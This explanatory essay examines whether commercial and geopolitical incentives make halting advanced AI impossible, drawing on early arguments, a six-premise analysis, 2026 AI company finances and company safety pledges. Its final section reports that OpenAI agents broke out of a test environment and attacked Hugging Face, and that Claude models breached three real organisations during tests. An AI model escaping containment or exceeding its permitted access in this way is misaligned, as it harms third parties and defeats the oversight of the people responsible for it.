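# Arguments that economic and political incentives make advanced AI impossible to halt

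## What the claim says and what would make it true

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the more capable ones that developers intend to build next. Many people believe that nobody can stop its development because companies profit from it, armed forces want it, and powerful people have staked their fortunes and reputations on it. Enthusiasts for the technology hold this belief, and so do some people who expect AI to end in disaster. Someone who accepts it will try to steer AI rather than stop it.

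### What a halt would stop

Developers train these systems with a program that feeds a model very large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, many billions of them, until its output improves. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for its users. People usually measure a training run's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and some laws set thresholds based on that number.

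Only a handful of companies train models at the frontier. Most are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features. A government that wanted to stop frontier training would therefore have few companies and factories to deal with, but each company has a great deal of money at stake and the means to defend it.

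A halt is any deliberate stop to the training of more capable AI systems. Existing systems could stay in use, so a bank or hospital could keep running its current model. Some advocates would also allow much new development. Keep The Future Human's chapter *Engineering the future* proposes preventing the development of uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the broad abilities of a human mind) and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed humans in nearly all cognitive work. People could still build many other forms of AI.

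Halts differ in who stops, for how long, and by what means. A halt can be unilateral, where one company or state stops while its rivals remain free to continue, or universal, where every developer able to train at the frontier stops. A pause ends after a set time or once stated conditions are met, whereas a ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end. In a conditional pause, one party stops first and will resume if the others do not follow. A company can choose to halt, a legislature can impose a halt by law, and states can agree on one by treaty.

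There are many ways to slow AI development without halting it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers and money from riskier projects to safer ones, and a stop to particular categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. She lists legislators, funders, chip sellers and the researchers themselves among the people who could bring these about.

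These differences matter because the claim of impossibility is far more plausible for some halts than for others. Nobody seriously doubts that one company could stop training for six months. A permanent worldwide ban that no developer ever breaks would be much harder to achieve, and people who call a halt impossible often seem to have that in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, argued that restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay the danger, since weaker actors would catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He was arguing against relying on a halt by the leaders, while granting that they could stop and that this would gain time. Grace thinks a couple of years could matter a lot, because safety research would continue and because public opinion and relations between states can change quickly.

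### Three meanings of "impossible"

"Nobody can halt AI" can mean that no one is able to, that no one has reason to, or that no one is likely to. Speakers easily switch between these meanings, and each requires different evidence.

Suppose that campaigners ask every frontier developer to stop training, once a year for ten years, and every developer refuses every time. A forecaster would be right to give a low probability to agreement in year eleven. But the refusals would not show that the developers were unable to stop, since any of them could end its training run the same day by stopping the job on its own machines. Showing inability would require different evidence, for instance that a developer who wanted to stop would lose control of the decision to investors or to a government.

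Having no reason to stop is different from being unable to stop. A company may have no reason to stop today because it would lose customers and gain nothing. If a legislature then imposes a fine larger than the profit the company expects, the company has a reason to stop, but the fine would make no difference if the company were truly unable to.

It is harder to judge whether a group of developers can stop training than whether a single developer can. Each one can stop its own training, but whether they can all stop together depends on whether they can bind one another to an agreement and check that everyone is keeping it. An argument that inspectors could never detect secret training is therefore more directly relevant than an argument about how much companies want to continue.

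### Early statements

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave one of the earliest and strongest versions of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). By the Singularity he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technological progress and existing models of the future stop working. He expected it between 2005 and 2030. He allowed that it might never come, because machine minds might be impossible or hardware might stop improving, but he did not think that politics could prevent it. Progress would continue, he wrote, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it." He argued that advances in automation bring competitive advantages, whether economic, military or even artistic, so compelling that laws against them only ensure that "someone else will get them first."

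That reason works well against a unilateral halt. If one country forbids a useful technology and its rivals do not, the rivals will get it. But Vinge applied it to a world in which all governments are afraid, where it is much weaker because the "someone else" would also live under a frightened government. He would need a further argument that frightened governments could not act together or could not control their own citizens, and he does not give one in the essay. He did care about the outcome. He listed human extinction among the possibilities and thought people could still influence the conditions in which the change began.

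Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, looked at similar pressures and reached the opposite conclusion in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired (2000) about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He observed that governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas corporations were developing the new technologies under strong financial incentives and competitive pressure. He also thought that projects acquire a momentum of their own and that an arms race is very hard to end once it has begun. The physicists at Los Alamos, for example, kept working on the atomic bomb after the defeat of Germany, the enemy that had prompted the work.

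Joy nevertheless called relinquishment (limiting development of the most dangerous technologies) the only realistic alternative. He did not believe it was too late. He pointed to the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, and he described verification (checking that others are keeping an agreement) as difficult but not unsolvable. He thought verification would be harder where forbidden work was harder to tell from legitimate work. Technologies with wide commercial uses would therefore need inspection on an unprecedented scale, which companies would resist to protect their secrets. So Joy accepted most of what believers in inevitability say about incentives but rejected their conclusion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied within months that the developments were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

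The version that names Wall Street and the armed forces comes from Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). Both men were building their own AGI system, OpenCog, and the last of their nine recommendations was to develop AGI sooner rather than later. So they had an interest in the conclusion, though their argument is more careful than most.

They considered two moments at which governments might impose a ban. One comes after what they called an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is close. They argued that some nations might then ban the technology, but others would continue for the benefits, and research would outpace negotiations. Countries would have time to agree on a treaty only if the breakthrough proved largely illusory and progress stalled. Monitoring would be "next to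 impossible" because a secret AGI project, unlike a nuclear test, has no physical effects that other countries can observe from a distance. A ban that many countries broke might be worse than none, because it would move the work to states with less concern for ethics.

The other moment comes before any such breakthrough. Here Goertzel and Pitt relied on the usefulness of the AI that already existed. Wall Street firms, with their influence over the US government, would not want to give up AI-based trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs. If the government banned the systems anyway, it could hardly stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical formula with a better machine-learning one. The US military would not give up its AI-based planning and scheduling systems, because it needed them to use its resources effectively.

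The passage is about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, that is already in use. A halt on training more capable general-purpose models would leave the trading and scheduling software in place. Goertzel and Pitt anticipated this objection and answered that nobody could draw the line between narrow AI and AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests that would separate progress towards AGI from ordinary AI, without reaching a definitive conclusion. That was a serious difficulty in 2012, but legislators have since drawn a cruder line based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold is imperfect, since better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, but a regulator can apply it without first defining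 intelligence. The judgement about monitoring is also out of date, because frontier training now takes huge data centres full of chips from very few factories, and data centres like that are much harder to hide than a small team of programmers.

They sum up by calling an explicit ban "very unlikely," which is a forecast, in terms of the three meanings set out above. Some of their reasons, such as the influence of Wall Street, concern what people want. Their claim about monitoring comes closest to showing that a ban could not work even if governments wanted it.

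By 2015 most writers on the risks of AGI rejected broad relinquishment. One common reason was that the world had never permanently given up a general-purpose technology with so many uses. Some who gave that reason still favoured regulation, because states had brought many other technologies under international rules and because an AGI arms race looked like one of the worst possible outcomes. The lack of precedent is a reason to expect relinquishment to fail, but it doesn't show that relinquishment is impossible, since the first agreement of any kind has no precedent.

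### The argument in six premises

Taken together, these statements and their later descendants amount to an argument with six premises:

1. Investors and companies expect to profit from more capable AI.
2. No company gains by stopping alone.
3. No state gains by stopping alone.
4. Those who would lose from a halt can block laws that would impose one.
5. These forces do not weaken with time.
6. No opposing force, such as fear, law, public opinion or enforcement, can outweigh them.

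Therefore nobody can halt advanced AI.

Premises 2 and 3 describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Premise 5 is sometimes a claim about lock-in, where earlier choices have made a course so hard to abandon that it continues even when those involved would prefer another.

Premises 1 to 5 can all be true while the conclusion is false. Together they imply a lasting push towards more capable AI that nobody escapes by acting alone, but not that this push is stronger than everything that might oppose it. Income tax meets similar conditions. Most taxpayers would be richer if they did not pay, no taxpayer gains by being the only one who does, wealthy people lobby against tax laws, and the wish to keep one's money does not fade. Governments still collect the tax because employers report wages, inspectors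 check returns and courts punish evasion. The comparison is weakest at premise 3, because no authority has the power over states that a tax office has over taxpayers, and a defender of the claim would do best to object there.

Premise 4 could replace premise 6 if the losers were able to block every law in every country indefinitely, since law would then no longer be an opposing force. But the evidence of lobbying usually supports a much weaker claim, that rich industries often defeat or weaken particular bills. Voters, rival industries and frightened officials also lobby, and which side prevails depends on how strong each is at the time.

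So the conclusion depends on premise 6. That premise would be true if developers could train frontier models where no inspector would ever find them, if the prize were so large that no penalty a state could impose would deter anyone from seeking it, or if the governments best placed to enforce a halt would always refuse to. The weaker conclusion that a halt is unlikely requires only that opposing forces will probably not outweigh the push. That argument is reasonable, and it allows that the odds could change.

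Grace suspects that people often accept premise 6 without noticing. Her "weak guess" is that in discussions of AI risk "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense." In her account, people treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. They dismiss a regulation as worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects, and they disregard any finite cost a law might impose because they assume economic incentives are all-powerful. She calls this a bad mental habit because real outcomes often depend on finite quantities, but adds that her diagnosis may well be unfair to the people she has in mind.

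She has some evidence that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious, well-resourced attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Demand for such a drug was enormous, since bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930, and no law or campaign stood in the way. One case cannot show how strong the pressure behind AI is, and AI already has far more money and attention than penicillin had in the 1930s. But the case is evidence against the general assumption that people develop a technology at once if the reward is large enough.

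Grace's point is limited, because a finite force can still be too strong to overcome. Steven Byrnes, another writer she quotes, expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like scientific research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He could grant that each of these pressures is finite and still expect regulation to fail. His forecast depends on how much support and resistance a halt would attract, and both can change.

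## Commercial profit as a reason not to stop

The first premise, that investors and companies expect to profit from more capable AI, is easy to support. Most developers still lose money, so their motive is future profit. They have borrowed, leased and built in anticipation of it, and a halt would now leave them paying for equipment they had meant to use on bigger models.

### How expected profit becomes pressure

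Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the easiest company to study because it had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It did so in a Form S-1, the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an initial public offering (IPO).

The pressure starts with the share price. Buyers paid $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which is about $68 billion a year at that pace. Investors therefore paid roughly 22 times annual revenue for a company that was making a small operating loss. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would need more than seventy years to earn back the purchase price, even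 with a 30% profit margin. Investors are paying for much larger future sales, which they expect to come from better models and wider use of the present ones.

The company then commits the money to computing. By the end of September, Anthropic had agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It could still get out of some of these commitments, but according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, it must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business. That is about six years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. One contract, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is over $9 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter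 revenue.

These bills are largely fixed, while most customers pay by use and can cut back when they like. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors slow growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Anthropic also said that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models. Managers facing those bills have a strong reason to train the next model, whatever they think of the risks.

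How much revenue depends on new models is less certain. Yeni Şafak reported that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But customers switch when a better model appears, and many would have kept paying for the old one if nothing had replaced it, so the figure does not prove that sales would dry up without new releases. The experience of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this autumn is more informative. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut and that its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. One of them said the November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. The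 disappointing model did not reduce OpenAI's existing sales, at least over those two months, but it stopped the growth that investors had paid for.

These incentives do not create a legal duty to keep training. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Outside investors who disliked a pause could sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money, but they could not outvote the founders.

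### Revenue, losses and spending in late 2026

Some of the industry's figures are much more reliable than others. US rules require an auditor to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the accounts for part of a year. Anthropic's results for 2023 to 2025, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), are therefore audited. Its 2026 figures, including the total for the first nine months in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), are company statements, though Anthropic can face legal action if they mislead investors.

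OpenAI is still private and publishes no comparable accounts. Most of its public figures come from press reports about what it tells investors, and they conflict. For example, the figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) conflict with those in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The 2026 totals for Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the companies' own forecasts, which Fitzgerald added up at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

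| Figure | Amount | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, operating loss in 2025 | $8.1 billion | Audited | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, revenue January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing | Moran |
| Anthropic, operating loss in third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | Company filing | Financial Express |
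| OpenAI, revenue in third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Press reports on an investor presentation | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI, operating loss in third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | Press reports, one citing an unnamed source | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI, operating loss "last quarter" | $13.5 billion | Press report, basis not given | Landymore |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue at end of September | Close to $50 billion | Finance chief, on the record | Hindustan Times |
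| OpenAI, annualised revenue at end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources | Hindustan Times |
| Four technology companies, capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts, added up | Fitzgerald |

The two figures for OpenAI's loss may measure different things. The lower one is 109% of revenue, and OpenAI reportedly told investors that its adjusted operating margin was minus 109%. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares, and the higher figure may include them, though this is a guess based on the matching percentages. OpenAI calculates "annualised revenue" by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it measures the current pace of income. OpenAI has never taken in $50 billion in a year.

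Anthropic's headline losses are misleading. It reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue, but $94.3 billion of that came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When a company becomes more valuable, the shares it has promised to lenders are worth more, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes this, was about $1.3 billion for the same period.

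Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after a record $81.3 billion share offering. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. They later fell below the $83 offer price but had recovered to 45% above it by 3 December. OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, after it cut both the size of the round and the valuation it sought.

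Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion this year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, mostly on chips and data centres. Spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre operators could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

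### Who would lose from a universal halt

The losses from a universal halt that left existing models in use would fall very unevenly.

If they stopped building more advanced models, AI developers would keep their customers but lose the prospect of much larger sales. Anthropic and OpenAI would suffer more than Google or Meta, which have large advertising businesses. OpenAI would be in a more precarious position than Anthropic because it spends about twice what it earns and depends on investors to cover the difference. Those investors might refuse once they no longer expected a better model.

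Chip makers would probably be hit sooner and harder. A developer buys chips every quarter while it is expanding, but only replacements once it has enough. Inference would still need chips, and demand for it could keep growing, but few buyers would order at today's rate. Some suppliers would also lose money as investors. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, as Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) reported.

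Companies that build and rent out data centres have long contracts, but these would protect them only as long as their tenants could pay. Oracle, for instance, relies on OpenAI as a major customer, and OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would be left with data centres and no obvious tenant of that size. Lenders to these companies are also exposed. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. The largest of them earn substantial income from other businesses, so their bondholders would probably be repaid. Lenders to firms whose only income is rent from AI developers face a much greater risk of losing money.

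Shareholders would lose the most money from a halt, because share prices already include the growth it would prevent. A one-third fall from the offer price would take $500 billion off Anthropic's value alone.

In a halt of this kind, customers would keep their current coding assistants and research tools but lose future improvements. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. These customers might also miss out on further price cuts. Data from the research firm Morningstar show that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, and competition between successive models has been one of the causes.

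### Why a shared halt might pay

If all developers stopped training new models together, they could gain the money that customers would have saved from price cuts. Each developer trains new models partly because the others do, and every release shortens the commercial life of existing models. In a joint halt, no developer would need a new model to keep its customers, and current models could hold their prices for longer.

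Suppose two companies each take in $10 billion a year in revenue, spend $3 billion serving customers and spend $5 billion training the next model, leaving each with a $2 billion profit. If one stops training alone, it saves $5 billion, but most of its customers leave for the rival's better model. Its revenue falls to $2 billion, its serving costs to $0.6 billion and its profit to $1.4 billion. If both stop, they keep their customers and each makes a $7 billion profit.

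Real developers would gain less than this. Many could not save the cost of training because they have already contracted to pay for the chips. Anthropic, for example, would still owe its $417 billion. It could use the chips to serve more customers, which would help a company that is short of capacity. But if every developer did so, the extra supply would push prices down.

The effect on profits would also depend on what the halt covered. A halt on all large training runs would preserve the leaders' advantage, but one that covered only systems more capable than today's best would let everyone else catch up to the limit, perhaps within months. Yeni Şafak cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind closed ones in performance. Once others had caught up, customers would choose on price, which could be ruinous for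 the companies now in front.

A developer might earn more next year under a universal halt and still lose half its market value, because investors had been counting on profits in the 2030s. Someone who has lent it money for three years might welcome the halt, but an employee whose savings are in its shares would not. Whether profit favours or opposes a universal halt therefore depends on whose profit is counted and over what period.

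Still, profit is a much clearer reason against one company stopping alone than against all companies stopping together, and Anthropic's stated position fits this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the company will not slow down by itself and wants the whole industry to slow down. Anyone who argues that profit makes stopping impossible therefore has to show that developers cannot bind one another to stop.

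### Whether calls for a slowdown are self-serving

Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's warnings about AI. Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft S-1 on 1 June 2026 and three days later published a case for preserving the option to slow or pause frontier development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* examines this sequence. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentioned a long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", meaning that Anthropic advertises its products by calling them dangerous.

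The charge became more specific in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and suggested that the largest companies should be free to coordinate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would not take his company public this year because of everything happening with safety. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) described the coordination as "cartelization" in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, which also included the suggestion that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason for a slowdown. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit output or keep prices up, and an agreement to delay new models could do both.

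Amodei replies that the time would be used for safety work. He wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On the day of the listing he promised to pace training for as long as safety required and said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure." Promises from a chief executive with shares to sell are weak evidence of motive. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence, and they mostly count against the charge. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at midyear, so it did not need a slowdown to stay solvent. It had also signed hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts, which would be unwise if it were counting on a profitable pause. The suspicion is more plausible for OpenAI, given its losses, although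 OpenAI said that it also ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

A slowdown could be wise even if its advocates would make money from it. If critics are right that they would, this weakens the argument that profit makes a halt impossible, because companies would want at least one form of halt. A mild, coordinated delay could be profitable even if a long stop would not be, but then whether profit prevents a halt depends on the halt's length and terms.

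### What could shrink the expected profit

Expected profits also depend on the law. In 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, a third of its revenue that year, to settle Bartz, a copyright case brought by authors. If courts or legislatures made developers pay for the damage their models cause, the expected return on a more dangerous model would fall even without a ban. A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any developer could bring sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

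But the settlement did not slow Anthropic down. Its revenue in the following half-year was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. A penalty meant to stop training would have to be far larger or apply to the training itself, and the companies would lobby against it.

Demand could fail even if legislators do nothing. In late October Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reported that, after investment, they had together spent $45.2 billion more cash in the third quarter than they brought in. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cited the Financial Times. Alphabet's shares then had their largest fall on record, losing nearly $500 billion in value, and The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) described slowing growth in the advertising and retail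 businesses that pay for much of the construction. The International Monetary Fund fears what it calls a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. The danger is greater because these companies are one another's customers, suppliers and shareholders.

If investment is this fragile, a pause might reduce funding for AI development as well as delay the next model. If all developers stopped for six months, shareholders who had bought for growth would sell, lenders would want higher interest, and half-finished data centres would lose their financing. When the pause ended, nobody might be willing to fund developers on the old terms. Developers would still have a profit motive, but much less money to act on it.

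There are good reasons to doubt that a pause would end the boom for long. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion of cash left over in the third quarter. A bankrupt developer's chips would go to a buyer, probably at a low price, which would make later training cheaper. Investors also regain confidence quickly. Three weeks after Alphabet's record fall, they bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the range it had first proposed. Nobody has tested how investors would respond to a halt that bound every developer, and the people with the most to lose from such a halt have good reason to resist it before it starts.

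## Whether one company can stop first

The second premise is that no company gains by stopping alone. People inside the companies often give this as a reason to carry on, saying that if they stop, someone less careful will build advanced AI. Even if they are right about their rivals, that may not justify taking part.

### Would a rival fill the gap?

If one American developer stopped, another would almost certainly take its place. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and the releases of November 2026 support this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another index. A customer who lost access to either model could have bought a similar one from the other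 company the same day.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work so closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China, since there would be less to copy or steal. Both sources consider a slowdown across the whole American industry, but if only one company stopped, Chinese developers could still follow the others.

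The claim that rivals would be less careful is harder to justify. Every company that uses the argument presents itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. If Anthropic stopped and its customers moved to OpenAI, the extra danger would depend on how much the two companies' safety practices differ, which outsiders can judge only roughly. A rival might also feel less need to hurry with one fewer competitor close behind it.

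A company that stays in the race for safety's sake has to use its position to change something. Amodei proposes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and rivals copy them. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes one of his examples, in which Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually take an interest in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic also spurs its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

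### Does that excuse taking part?

An AI developer's defence for not stopping depends on the difference the company makes, and the existence of a rival does little to establish one. Similarly, a getaway driver cannot excuse himself by proving that the gang had a second driver. He has a somewhat better defence if the second driver was a drunk who would have run people over, but he has to show that this was likely and that he drove carefully himself. The same applies to a developer that claims its rival would be more reckless.

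Some critics reject even the better defence. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, calls it the familiar claim that doing an evil thing is fine because someone else would do it anyway. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes asking whether the world would be better if everyone acted on the same rule. "Build it first because we are the good guys" does badly on that test, because every competitor can adopt it with equal sincerity. Each can then cite the others as the "someone else", and they all keep racing even if each would rather stop.

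Buterin's test is weaker against a company whose rival would continue whatever anyone else did. That company's choice affects only who builds advanced AI first, and a person who judges acts by their results may think that taking part is right. The dispute then depends on whether the rival really would continue.

Whichever side is right, the moral argument has little bearing on whether a company is able to stop, because someone who accepts the excuse has decided to continue. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But in the same sentence he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he evidently thinks his own company could stop.

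### The cost of a four-month pause

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how quickly others would catch up with a company that stopped alone. The best model remains the best for a median of about seven weeks, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

Suppose a company releases the world's best model on 1 January and would normally release its successor on 1 July. It immediately stops all work on the successor for four months. If its lead lasts the median seven weeks, a rival overtakes it around 19 February. Four months is about two and a half times that long, so the lead would probably change hands about twice before the company resumes work on 1 May.

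Around 1 May, an open-weight model matches the one the company is selling. Without the pause, the company would compete with a free equivalent for two months, until its successor came out on 1 July. The four-month pause delays the successor to 1 November, which triples to six months the time in which customers have little reason to pay a premium.

A six-week pause would do much less damage. It would end before the median date for losing the lead, and the company would compete with a free equivalent for about three and a half months.

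The example leaves out several things that would reduce the company's losses from stopping. Epoch's figures describe competition in which every leading company keeps advancing, and followers who learn from the leader might take longer to catch up if it stopped. A company that fell to second on an index would still keep some customers, since many have built their systems around one supplier. The company's engineers could also make the existing model cheaper or more useful, and the chips reserved for training could serve more users.

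The estimate also omits effects that would make a pause more damaging to the company. Researchers who want to work on the newest systems might leave, and investors might lose confidence. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that a pause would set a company back further if AI came to do all the work of AI research. Today a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind, but a rival with thousands of automated researchers might make several months' worth of progress in that time.

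The example also leaves out the value of safety. If the four-month pause prevented an accident that would have brought lawsuits and a government ban, it might pay for itself on commercial grounds alone.

### Safety pledges and their exceptions

The companies wrote this fear of rivals into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. It allows OpenAI to relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has changed the level of risk, announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Rodriguez's summary, that OpenAI may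 cut corners if someone else does, leaves out these conditions, though they are weakened by the fact that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading companies are usually only a few months apart, so this condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing nearly all the time.

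By contrast, an older pledge in OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. In *Special Report*, Liron Shapira lists the clause among the statements that campaigners for a pause now hold companies to. The clause has had no visible effect, and OpenAI would again decide whether a rival qualified.

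These clauses are good evidence that the companies believe the second premise. They are weaker evidence of what the companies will do, because they allow a company to continue but don't require it to. Nine months after removing its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model even though OpenAI was level with it or nearly so.

### The pauses of 2026

In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models it was preparing for release. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28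 August. The company was also worried by the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, its unreleased model. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company that they could not tell whether it was safe.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had suspended cyber evaluations run with outside parties and the riskier simulated settings in which its models practise tasks. The rest of its training continued.

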